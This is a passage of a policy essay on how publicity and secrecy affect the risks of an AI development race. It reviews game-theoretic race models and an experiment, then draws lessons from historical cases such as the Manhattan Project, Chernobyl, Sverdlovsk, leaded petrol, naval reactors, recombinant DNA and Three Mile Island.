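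The risk is lowest in every row when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Frontier developers constantly test their own models, so the useful comparison is between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Sharing capability information raises the risk in three of the four races. It lowers the risk when µ = 1 and e = 0.5, because capability then matters less relative to cutting corners, and the teams are less hostile to each other.

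In this example, adding a third team raises the risk more than sharing information does. When two teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises by 9 percentage points, from 33% to 42%. Adding a third team raises it by 17 points if teams know only their own capabilities and by 11 if they know everyone's. So publicity that attracts one new competitor could do more harm than publicity that informs the existing two. However, when µ is high and teams know only their own capabilities, more teams make a race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took a big risk.

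### When information makes rivals relax

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck, and treated the competitors as states. In their version, a competitor that leads by d after subtracting its safety level wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m·d))

where m is the race's decisiveness. With m = 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning. With m = 6, it gives 95%, and as m grows without limit, the result approaches the earlier model, in which any lead wins.

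Competitors who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut their precautions if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the danger from close races outweighs the benefit of sharing information only when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9), sharing information became riskier than keeping it private when m, which measures decisiveness, rose above about 6. In less decisive races, where luck may determine the winner, keeping capabilities private was more dangerous. Rivals who know they are closely matched have little reason to risk disaster in such a race, but a competitor that wrongly fears it is far behind may still take that risk.

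This substantially limits the earlier result, because developers can't be sure that cutting a safety test will win them the race. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI companies regularly published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict. But nobody knows how much these companies would have spent on safety if they had kept their results private. The researchers also warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

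A race may become more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that they could build a bomb, and the work became faster and more secret. The race to build frontier AI could also become more decisive if models speed up the research that produces their successors, since a small lead could then grow quickly. This is a problem for Kokotajlo's disclosure rules, which would take effect when models reached high scores on certain tests. By then the race might be so decisive that publishing capabilities would increase the danger.

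Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If losing competitors run dangerous tests too, each competitor benefits less from its own precautions, which gives it a reason to take fewer. Weaker competitors also have a reason to take more, because their choices now affect the risk even if they lose. The researchers found that the first effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises. Their version fits frontier AI better, because a developer in third place can still lose control of its model. It also makes new entrants more worrying, since each could cause a disaster without winning.

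Their historical examples show that a race can be famous and badly understood at the same time. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles quickly. In 1961 Americans learned that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had 40. Accurate information might have slowed that race, but it can also speed one up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the American government that it had underestimated a close rival, so it sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't independently test it.

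### What rivals know without publicity

Both models are about what competitors know, which can differ greatly from what the public notices. A developer can learn about a rival's unreleased model by hiring its staff, talking to shared investors or spying, all without the public knowing. A chatbot can also excite millions of people even though its abilities wouldn't surprise a rival's engineers. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out spying, voluntary disclosure and the decision to enter a race, which are the main ways publicity could matter.

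Kokotajlo used to fear that openness would cause a race, and that a developer would win it by cutting corners on safety or by using its AI aggressively to take power from others. He changed his mind about openness partly because he thinks this race is already happening to a large extent. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that the Chinese government will discover what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb project while it was still secret from Congress. He thinks a serious slowdown requires countries to agree to proceed cautiously.

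One reader of the essay objected that American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project, so published results might tell them a lot they would not otherwise learn. The reader added that disclosure could also slow progress, since companies might invest less in discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves. The objection is a good one for competition within the United States, because Kokotajlo's argument about spying applies mainly to foreign governments. Google's response to ChatGPT also suggests that even a large company with its own chatbot had not yet been racing as hard as it could.

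China may not be racing as hard as it can either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet appear determined to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They point out that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also fear that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one, which would make alarm about a foreign rival one of the most dangerous forms of public attention. But they rely mostly on what China says and does in public, and a secret programme might leave little evidence of that kind.

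### An experiment on people in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people recruited online to race in pairs. Each person played a company and chose between two options every round: Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

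The player who had moved furthest won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers analysed 338 people's choices. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that general attitudes to risk would affect choices, but the data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the level of risk may not be the only reason the groups chose differently.

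The more interesting results come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind chose Unsafe more often mainly after both players had chosen Safe, and that result was statistically significant in only one of two similar analyses. A simpler analysis found a slight association in the opposite direction.

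The players always saw each other's moves, so the experiment can't show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. It does suggest that seeing a rival take risks encourages people to take risks too. Publicity about developers' safety practices might therefore make rivals more careful or less careful, depending on what it reveals. The players also had less at stake than real developers, because a setback in the game hurt only the winner, while an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

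### Whether the public could push for a joint slowdown

Competitors in the race models can't agree to slow down, but an alarmed public might push governments to make such an agreement. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) studied when self-interest would lead two states to agree to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, an estimate the researchers based on surveys of experts. They call the harm from losing control C and measure it relative to the benefit of a safe win, which they set at 1.

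Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and small leads matter a great deal. The researchers' formulas then give three possible outcomes:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

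When the researchers' measure of uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less likely to bring victory.

Public attention could help if it led governments to take the harm from losing control more seriously. But between the two thresholds, attention in only one country would push its government to pause while its rival continued, which is a mistake in the model. Campaigners would need to reach both governments, and each would need evidence that the other had stopped. A joint pause would therefore require some disclosure about capabilities. However, Roussel and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that states would be more willing to pause if they were unsure who was ahead.

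The researchers argue that governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order and international summits. But polls about AI risk measure opinion more than salience, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The model treats each country as a single player, so it leaves out companies that might resist or lobby against a pause.

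### Publicity about capabilities and publicity about risk

How publicity affects a race depends on what it reveals. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) considers openness about safety measures and about an AI's goals probably beneficial. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors. A developer might then lose the race if it used any safety method that slowed its work or limited its model's performance. So publishing a way to detect deception in a model is less likely to intensify a race than publishing a way to make the model more capable.

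Some information about a model reveals both its capabilities and its risks. A warning that a model can help someone design a pathogen also shows rivals how capable it is in biology. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing its conclusion without the technical details, but rivals would still learn that the capability exists.

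Warnings about risk can attract competitors too. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they worried about what Google might do with advanced AI. They expected someone to build it and wanted to be a safer alternative. A public campaign could have the same effect if it convinced investors or governments that AI was extremely powerful without convincing them to hold back.

Developers publicise their models' capabilities to attract customers, investors and staff, and they would probably continue even if safety specialists and politicians avoided discussing frontier AI. Avoiding the subject could therefore remove much of the publicity about its risks but leave the publicity that does most to intensify the race.

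## Technologies that developed with little public attention

Governments and companies have developed dangerous technologies with little public attention. Sometimes officials hid the work from other experts as well as the public, and sometimes the facts were available but few people looked at them. The difference matters because people who want frontier AI kept out of election campaigns, such as Leicht, do not want it hidden from independent evaluators.

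### The Manhattan Project

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that cost about $2.2 billion. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million for it through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the reporter Catie Edmondson. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders told other members that the money was for the war and should not be questioned. Senator Harry Truman asked about the expense, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman became vice-president in January 1945 but learned what the project was for only after President Roosevelt died that April, about four months before the United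 States bombed Hiroshima.

In early 1945, a congressman named Engel wanted to see the project's costs. In a memo, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown covering land, housing and roads, which he believed would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested that two senators and two congressmen of outstanding discretion might tour the main sites. Officials would therefore control what legislators saw, and congressional leaders who already knew about the project would help choose who went on the tour.

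The secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, and that the officials who wrote its internal history in 1944 still believed they had prevented any substantial loss of information. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, was already passing information to Soviet intelligence, which in early 1945 knew far more about the bomb than the American vice-president did.

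Experts inside the Manhattan Project checked one another's work better than Congress did. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which would release more heat and burn the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division. They took it seriously, and Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run such a risk, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

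Their check compared the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation, since the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Three project scientists set out the full calculation in a 1946 report and found that the losses were always larger. At the most dangerous temperature, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and only a bomb far bigger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature.

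This is good evidence that a small secret group can handle a catastrophic risk well. Teller could raise the alarm freely, his colleagues knew enough to test it, and all of them would have died in the catastrophe too. But the first test took place in July 1945, a year before the full report, and nobody outside the project had reviewed the earlier calculations. American weapons scientists also made serious mistakes in secret. A hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 yielded about 15 megatons, 2.5 times what they had predicted, because they had underestimated how one form of lithium would react. An error that large in the fusion rate would have eliminated the 1.6 safety margin, although the temperature needed for ignition could not have been reached anyway.

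Ordinary citizens could not have corrected that physics, and consulting more physicists abroad would have risked telling Germany about the bomb. Public attention could have mattered more to the decision to continue. The project began largely out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The Department of Energy (2010) writes that an intelligence mission dispelled this fear in 1944, but work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of the news. If Congress had known about the project, it might have asked why the work was continuing, though it might also have approved because the war against Japan was not over.

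Secrecy helped the Manhattan Project's managers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls it "a blessing in disguise" when describing how they put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes. Legislators who had followed each expensive failure might have stopped funding the project. Secrecy therefore helps explain the project's speed, but speed is an advantage only to someone who wants the technology sooner.

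### The Leningrad accident and Chernobyl

Soviet officials hid a reactor accident from the engineers who most needed to know about it. The reactor was an RBMK, a large type cooled by water. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the nuclear reaction going, so when it boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water.

The control rods had a separate fault. Operators lowered them into the reactor to absorb neutrons and slow the reaction, but each rod had a length of graphite beneath the absorbing part. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. An emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power for a few seconds.

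In the early hours of 30 November 1975, staff at the Leningrad nuclear plant who were trying to disconnect a turbine generator for repair disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor shut down automatically. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, write that the operators hurried to restart it because their managers put electricity targets ahead of the operating rules. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the reactor, and the operators withdrew nearly all the control rods to overcome it. Power then rose too fast in one area and a fuel channel burst. The plant released radioactive material, and nobody warned people nearby.

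The ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme owned the plant and investigated alone. Energy ministry staff were preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, but they could not join the investigation or read its findings. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, went to the Leningrad control room the next day but could not see the log, because the director had forbidden staff to share it with the energy ministry.

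Yusov and colleagues draw mostly on memoirs, so details like this one are uncertain. But *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, supports the main point that operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. A Soviet commission's findings, printed with that report, date the government's approval of the design for the second half of the Chernobyl plant, including the reactor that later exploded, to 1 December 1975, the day after the Leningrad accident.

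After the Leningrad accident, officials added a rule that operators must shut down an RBMK if its control-rod margin fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. Chernobyl's staff received this rule without the explanation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they thought it was there to help them spread power evenly through the reactor. They did not know that with too few rods in place, the emergency shutdown might fail or make things worse. During a test on 26 April 1986, they let the margin fall below the limit and then pressed the shutdown button. The IAEA's advisers think the rods probably helped turn a dangerous surge into a disaster.

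Secrecy between ministries explains only part of this failure. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could increase the reactor's power. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but did not make them. Engineers widely believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. The state committee for nuclear safety could not insist on the changes, because it was only about three years old at the time of the Chernobyl disaster and belonged to the same authorities that built the plants. Even the KGB, the Soviet security service, had a report on the structural flaws of Chernobyl's reactors by August 1984. The Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* summarises that report.

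Foreign experts identified the fault in Chernobyl's control rods with much less information than Soviet experts had. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the operators for the disaster and did not mention the fault. Foreign analysts found it hard to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet figures, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. As the IAEA's advisers also concluded, a competent independent review before the disaster would probably have found the fault.

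Wider public attention is a less convincing remedy, because Soviet citizens could not vote the government out or read a free press. The authorities also worked to prevent such attention. NDTV's *Soviet documents reveal cover-ups at Chernobyl nuclear plant before 1986 disaster* (2021) says that after a release at the plant in 1982, the KGB reported on measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumours". In a country where voters could punish officials, news of the 1975 and 1982 accidents might have made it much harder to leave the rods unchanged.

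### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores because maintenance staff had not replaced a filter in a vent, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, heard that one shift had removed a clogged filter and left a note for the next, whose workers missed it for several hours (as retold in Dawn). The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so its officials could not admit the cause without admitting the programme, and they blamed contaminated meat instead.

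More than a decade later, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues reconstructed the outbreak in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of the dead. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Nearly all the victims they could map had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from the facility, and livestock had died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April and rarely did so again that month.

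Concealment probably led to more deaths. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the military did not tell local health authorities what they were dealing with. Doctors confirmed anthrax by laboratory tests on 11 April, nine days after the release. Meselson and colleagues' case list includes at least 14 deaths before that day and at least 48 on or after it. Some people fell ill more than a month after breathing in the spores, which left time to give antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind.

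The false story also sent help to the wrong places. Health teams disinfected kitchens and gave antibiotics to patients' households, while officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. But many victims had inhaled the spores at work, so a patient's colleagues could be in more danger than the patient's family. Posters and newspapers told residents about anthrax and warned them about meat. The public was paying attention, but the people who knew the truth had directed that attention to the wrong danger. (A voluntary vaccination programme did reach about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible.)

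Independent experts were misled as well. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, examined the American intelligence for the CIA and doubted it. When Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation at meetings in the United States in 1988, Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. He changed his mind after his team visited the city in 1992 and 1993, examined autopsy slides and traced where victims had been. An able, independent reviewer had reached the wrong conclusion from evidence that one side selected, and the same could happen to an evaluator who sees only what an AI developer chooses to show.

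The accident did not end the weapons programme. Wampler and Blanton describe how the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where a new plant could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal. Soviet newspapers and magazines began to demand an investigation in 1990, after censorship eased. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992 and banned the programme. Public pressure may have helped, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed, and it is unclear which mattered more.

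### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol went on open sale in 1923, two years after researchers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, but they did not know whether small amounts from exhaust fumes would harm the whole population over many years.

Public attention came suddenly in October 1924, when five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey plant that made the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead. Some of the workers hallucinated, and newspapers named the product "loony gas". New York City and several other places banned it. The manufacturer, Ethyl, suspended sales in May 1925, and the US surgeon general called a conference. There, Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that slow poisoning could become widespread before anyone noticed.

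A committee of experts then spent about seven months on the question, examined 252 men, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for government-funded research to continue. Sales resumed, newspapers turned to other subjects, and Congress did not fund the research.

The industry funded the research on the health effects of leaded petrol. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the leading authority on the subject for about four decades, and his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive. Kehoe argued that lead occurred naturally in the human body and did no harm below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples, estimated that Americans carried about a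 hundred times the natural amount. Earlier researchers had mistaken widespread pollution for a natural baseline. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s, and average levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

This case is the clearest example of harm from low public attention, because secrecy can't explain it. Kehoe published his work, but few scientists had the money to challenge it. In 1924 and 1925, the dramatic deaths of workers drew enough attention to halt sales and make factories safer, but that attention faded once the deaths stopped. If voters had stayed interested for a few more years, Congress might have paid for the follow-up studies. These might not have settled the matter quickly, since chemists in the 1920s could not measure small amounts of lead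 as well as Patterson could. But scientists independent of the industry would have had more reason to look for harm and forty years to find it.

### US naval reactors

The US Navy's reactors are the strongest evidence that a secretive programme can be safe. The Navy classifies much of their design and performance. Since it launched its first nuclear submarine in 1954, its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years, and the Navy says none has had an accident or released enough radioactivity to harm people or the environment. A serious accident would have been hard to hide, because the ships visit foreign ports and thousands of sailors serve on them.

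The reactors' design is part of the explanation. Naval reactors use water under high pressure, and as the water heats up and expands, the nuclear reaction weakens. A small surge in power therefore tends to correct itself, whereas in the conditions at Chernobyl a small surge led to further increases in power.

The organisation also differed from its Soviet counterparts. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than thirty years, and his office was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it could not blame another ministry for a fault or assume that somebody else would fix it. Rickover held positions in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, so neither could easily overrule him. His successors serve eight-year terms, so they stay in office longer than most of the officials who might press them to cut corners.

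Rickover interviewed prospective officers himself. Crews trained for about a year before joining a ship, half of that time on a working reactor. Examiners regularly board ships to test crews and can stop a crew from operating its reactor. The office keeps its own representatives at shipyards, who report to headquarters instead of the yard's managers. It also collects reports of small mistakes so that it can learn from them, even though it has had no large ones.

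The board that investigated the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* held up the naval programme as an example for NASA. It was especially interested in the programme's independent technical authority. Only the people who set safety requirements could waive them, and they did not answer to the people who had to meet a schedule. The board also praised the programme's managers for seeking out disagreement. If nobody objected to a proposal, the managers were expected to look for objections themselves.

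The secrecy had limits, too. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside specialists that also examined civilian power stations, reviewed the Navy's designs, and a congressional committee followed the programme closely. Rickover also knew that one bad accident could close foreign ports to nuclear ships and might end the programme. So although the public rarely thought about naval reactors, fear of the public's reaction to an accident gave the Navy another reason to prevent one.

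Other secret reactor programmes had much worse safety records. Reactor accidents on the Soviet submarines K-19 in 1961 and K-27 in 1968 killed at least 17 sailors in total, and an explosion during the refuelling of K-431 killed 10 people in 1985. Three men died in 1961 at SL-1, an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho where pulling a single control rod too far by hand could start a runaway reaction. The programmes with good records were also secret, so secrecy can't explain the difference. Independent authority, careful design and training are better explanations, although there are too few cases for historians to separate their effects.

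The Navy's record also includes failures. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a leaking pipe had probably caused the reactor to shut down, which left the submarine without the power to climb. The reactor harmed nobody directly, but a rule that protected it may have made the submarine less safe, and the Navy later changed its restart procedures. Technical discipline also didn't ensure good conduct. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover for accepting gifts from a company that built its submarines.

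### When a quiet programme corrects itself

In these cases, keeping facts from other experts and losing the public's attention caused different failures.

| Case | Who lacked important facts | What would most plausibly have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Nearly all of Congress, and Truman until April 1945 | Informed legislators, for the decision to continue after 1944 |
| Soviet reactors | Operators at Chernobyl | Sharing the findings, and a regulator able to order repairs |
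| Sverdlovsk | Local doctors, residents and foreign experts | Telling doctors at once; public exposure of the weapons programme |
| Leaded petrol | Everyone, about the effects of long exposure | Lasting public interest, leading to independent research |
| US naval reactors | The public, about technical details | Little, as far as reactor safety is concerned |

Sharing information among experts would have helped the operators at Chernobyl and the doctors at Sverdlovsk most. This supports Leicht's view that outside evaluators can reduce danger without a public campaign. But the case of leaded petrol shows that when the public loses interest, the industry may become the only remaining funder of research, and open publication then does little good.

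Information also has to reach somebody who can act on it and does not depend on the programme's output. The Ignalina discovery reached every plant with an RBMK, but nothing changed because the designer could ignore it. In the US Navy, the people who learned of a fault could stop a ship. Safety staff at frontier AI developers may find faults quickly, but they usually answer to the executives who decide when to release a model, so they are closer to the position of the engineers at Ignalina. A developer could give them more independence without informing the public.

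Small failures also have to be informative. Naval crews reported minor mistakes on reactors whose physics they understood, and the designs changed slowly enough for the lessons to stay useful. AI developers replace their models every few months and often can't explain why a model misbehaved, so a lesson from one model may not apply to the next. This makes the naval approach harder to copy, even for developers that want to.

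Finally, programmes that get little public attention correct problems most readily when doing so serves their own purpose. The Navy needed a reactor that would not melt, and the Manhattan Project's scientists needed a bomb that would not burn the atmosphere. At Sverdlovsk, removing the danger would have meant ending the programme, so its managers responded to the accident by moving it. Ethyl could make its factories safer and keep selling, but proof that exhaust fumes were harmful would have ended its business. An AI developer likewise has more reason to fix a model that doesn't follow its staff's instructions than to look for evidence that it should withdraw a profitable one.

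## Technologies that developed under heavy public attention

The public lost interest in leaded petrol within about two years, but it watched genetic engineering and nuclear power closely for much longer. The latter two cases help show whether ordinary people can examine a technical danger competently, and what drawbacks their attention has. A more recent case, mirror life, began when scientists publicised a danger that did not yet exist.

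### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

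In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Nobody had yet been harmed, but scientists seem to have complied.

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed that riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside the lab, and that scientists would not do the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

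Scientists controlled the agenda at Asilomar, though people often cite the meeting as a model of openness. They set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They let journalists attend on condition that nobody published until the meeting ended. The public had no part in the decisions and learned of them afterward.

### The Cambridge review board

The public did take part in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of containment. Some Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with Harvard for years, held crowded hearings in the summer of 1976. The city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt, and the city set up a review board of residents.

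The board's members included a doctor, a nurse, a structural engineer, a philosopher and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them worked on recombinant DNA. Over about four months they heard dozens of hours of testimony from both sides, and held a mock trial in which opposing scientists argued their case. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, provided that laboratories also tested their bacteria for antibiotic resistance and monitored their workers, and that a city committee oversaw them. The council made these recommendations law in February.

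The board did a competent job. It followed a technical dispute and made moderate recommendations. It also helped close a gap in the NIH guidelines, which bound only institutions that took federal money. The city's law covered every laboratory in Cambridge. The board's work supports Cathy Rogers's view that specialists underestimate how well ordinary people understand complicated subjects. Opponents of nuclear power stations acquired similar skills. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, they had to learn regulatory law and each plant's specific faults before anyone would take them seriously.

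But it was an easy test in one respect, because the danger turned out to be small. A board that understood very little could also have looked wise by approving the research with a few precautions. Nobody knows whether the members would have noticed a serious danger that most experts had missed. Eminent scientists on both sides also lived nearby and were free to speak. A similar board examining an unreleased AI model would need access to the developer's staff, some of whom would have to be willing to disagree with their employer in front of the board.

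The wider public debate was less careful. In May 1977 Vellucci asked the National Academy of Sciences to investigate newspaper reports of an orange-eyed creature and a hairy nine-foot one, in case recombinant DNA experiments had produced them. The board was created because of public attention, but it showed good judgment because its few members studied one question for months.

### Why the rules became looser

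Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, and none became law. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the research. Biologists lobbied hard against it, and new evidence helped them. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Lobbyists also cited an experiment suggesting that bacteria could combine DNA from different species without human help, although critics thought the lobbyists overstated its importance.

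The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then, scientists in a high-security laboratory had run an experiment close to the one Berg had postponed. They exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

The rules hindered research while they were in force. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria had to use a British military laboratory, because none available to it at home met the requirements. The attempt failed, and a rival group in California succeeded by using artificial DNA, which the guidelines restricted less. So the delay was short, and the rules affected scientists' choice of method more than whether they succeeded.

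The history of the recombinant DNA rules is a counterexample to the pattern that Kuran and Sunstein described at Love Canal, where a law stayed in force after the evidence no longer supported it. One likely reason is that Congress never wrote the DNA rules into law, so an agency could revise them as evidence arrived. Another is that thousands of biologists wanted looser rules and had the expertise to argue for them, whereas nobody gained much by reopening the question at Love Canal.

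### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. People living nearby received, on average, less radiation than people get from natural sources in two days, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024).

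President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny, and one of its members was a homemaker who lived near the plant. The commission found that a similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977 and that operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Few people outside the industry had heard of the Ohio incident, and it was not properly examined until after the famous accident at Three Mile Island.

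Regulators then required better control rooms, more training and more thorough emergency plans. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit every American plant and share lessons from small faults. The institute keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential. Intense public alarm therefore led to a system of expert review that most of the public has never heard of.

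No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, though meltdowns are so rare that this is weak evidence. Reliability is slightly better evidence. Poberejsky and Gex note that American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000. Plants with fewer unexpected shutdowns are probably safer as well as more productive. However, market reforms in the 1990s also gave owners a reason to run their plants better.

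### How much Three Mile Island reduced construction

Poberejsky and Gex argue that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped the growth of nuclear power in the United States. They compared the country with a weighted combination of other countries whose nuclear construction had followed a similar path before the accident. They estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. They also calculate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths from air pollution.

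*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) argues that the nuclear industry was already failing. Utilities ordered no reactors for decades after 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, and by about 3% a year afterward. By the early 1980s utilities had far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates of around 20% made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would take years to build.

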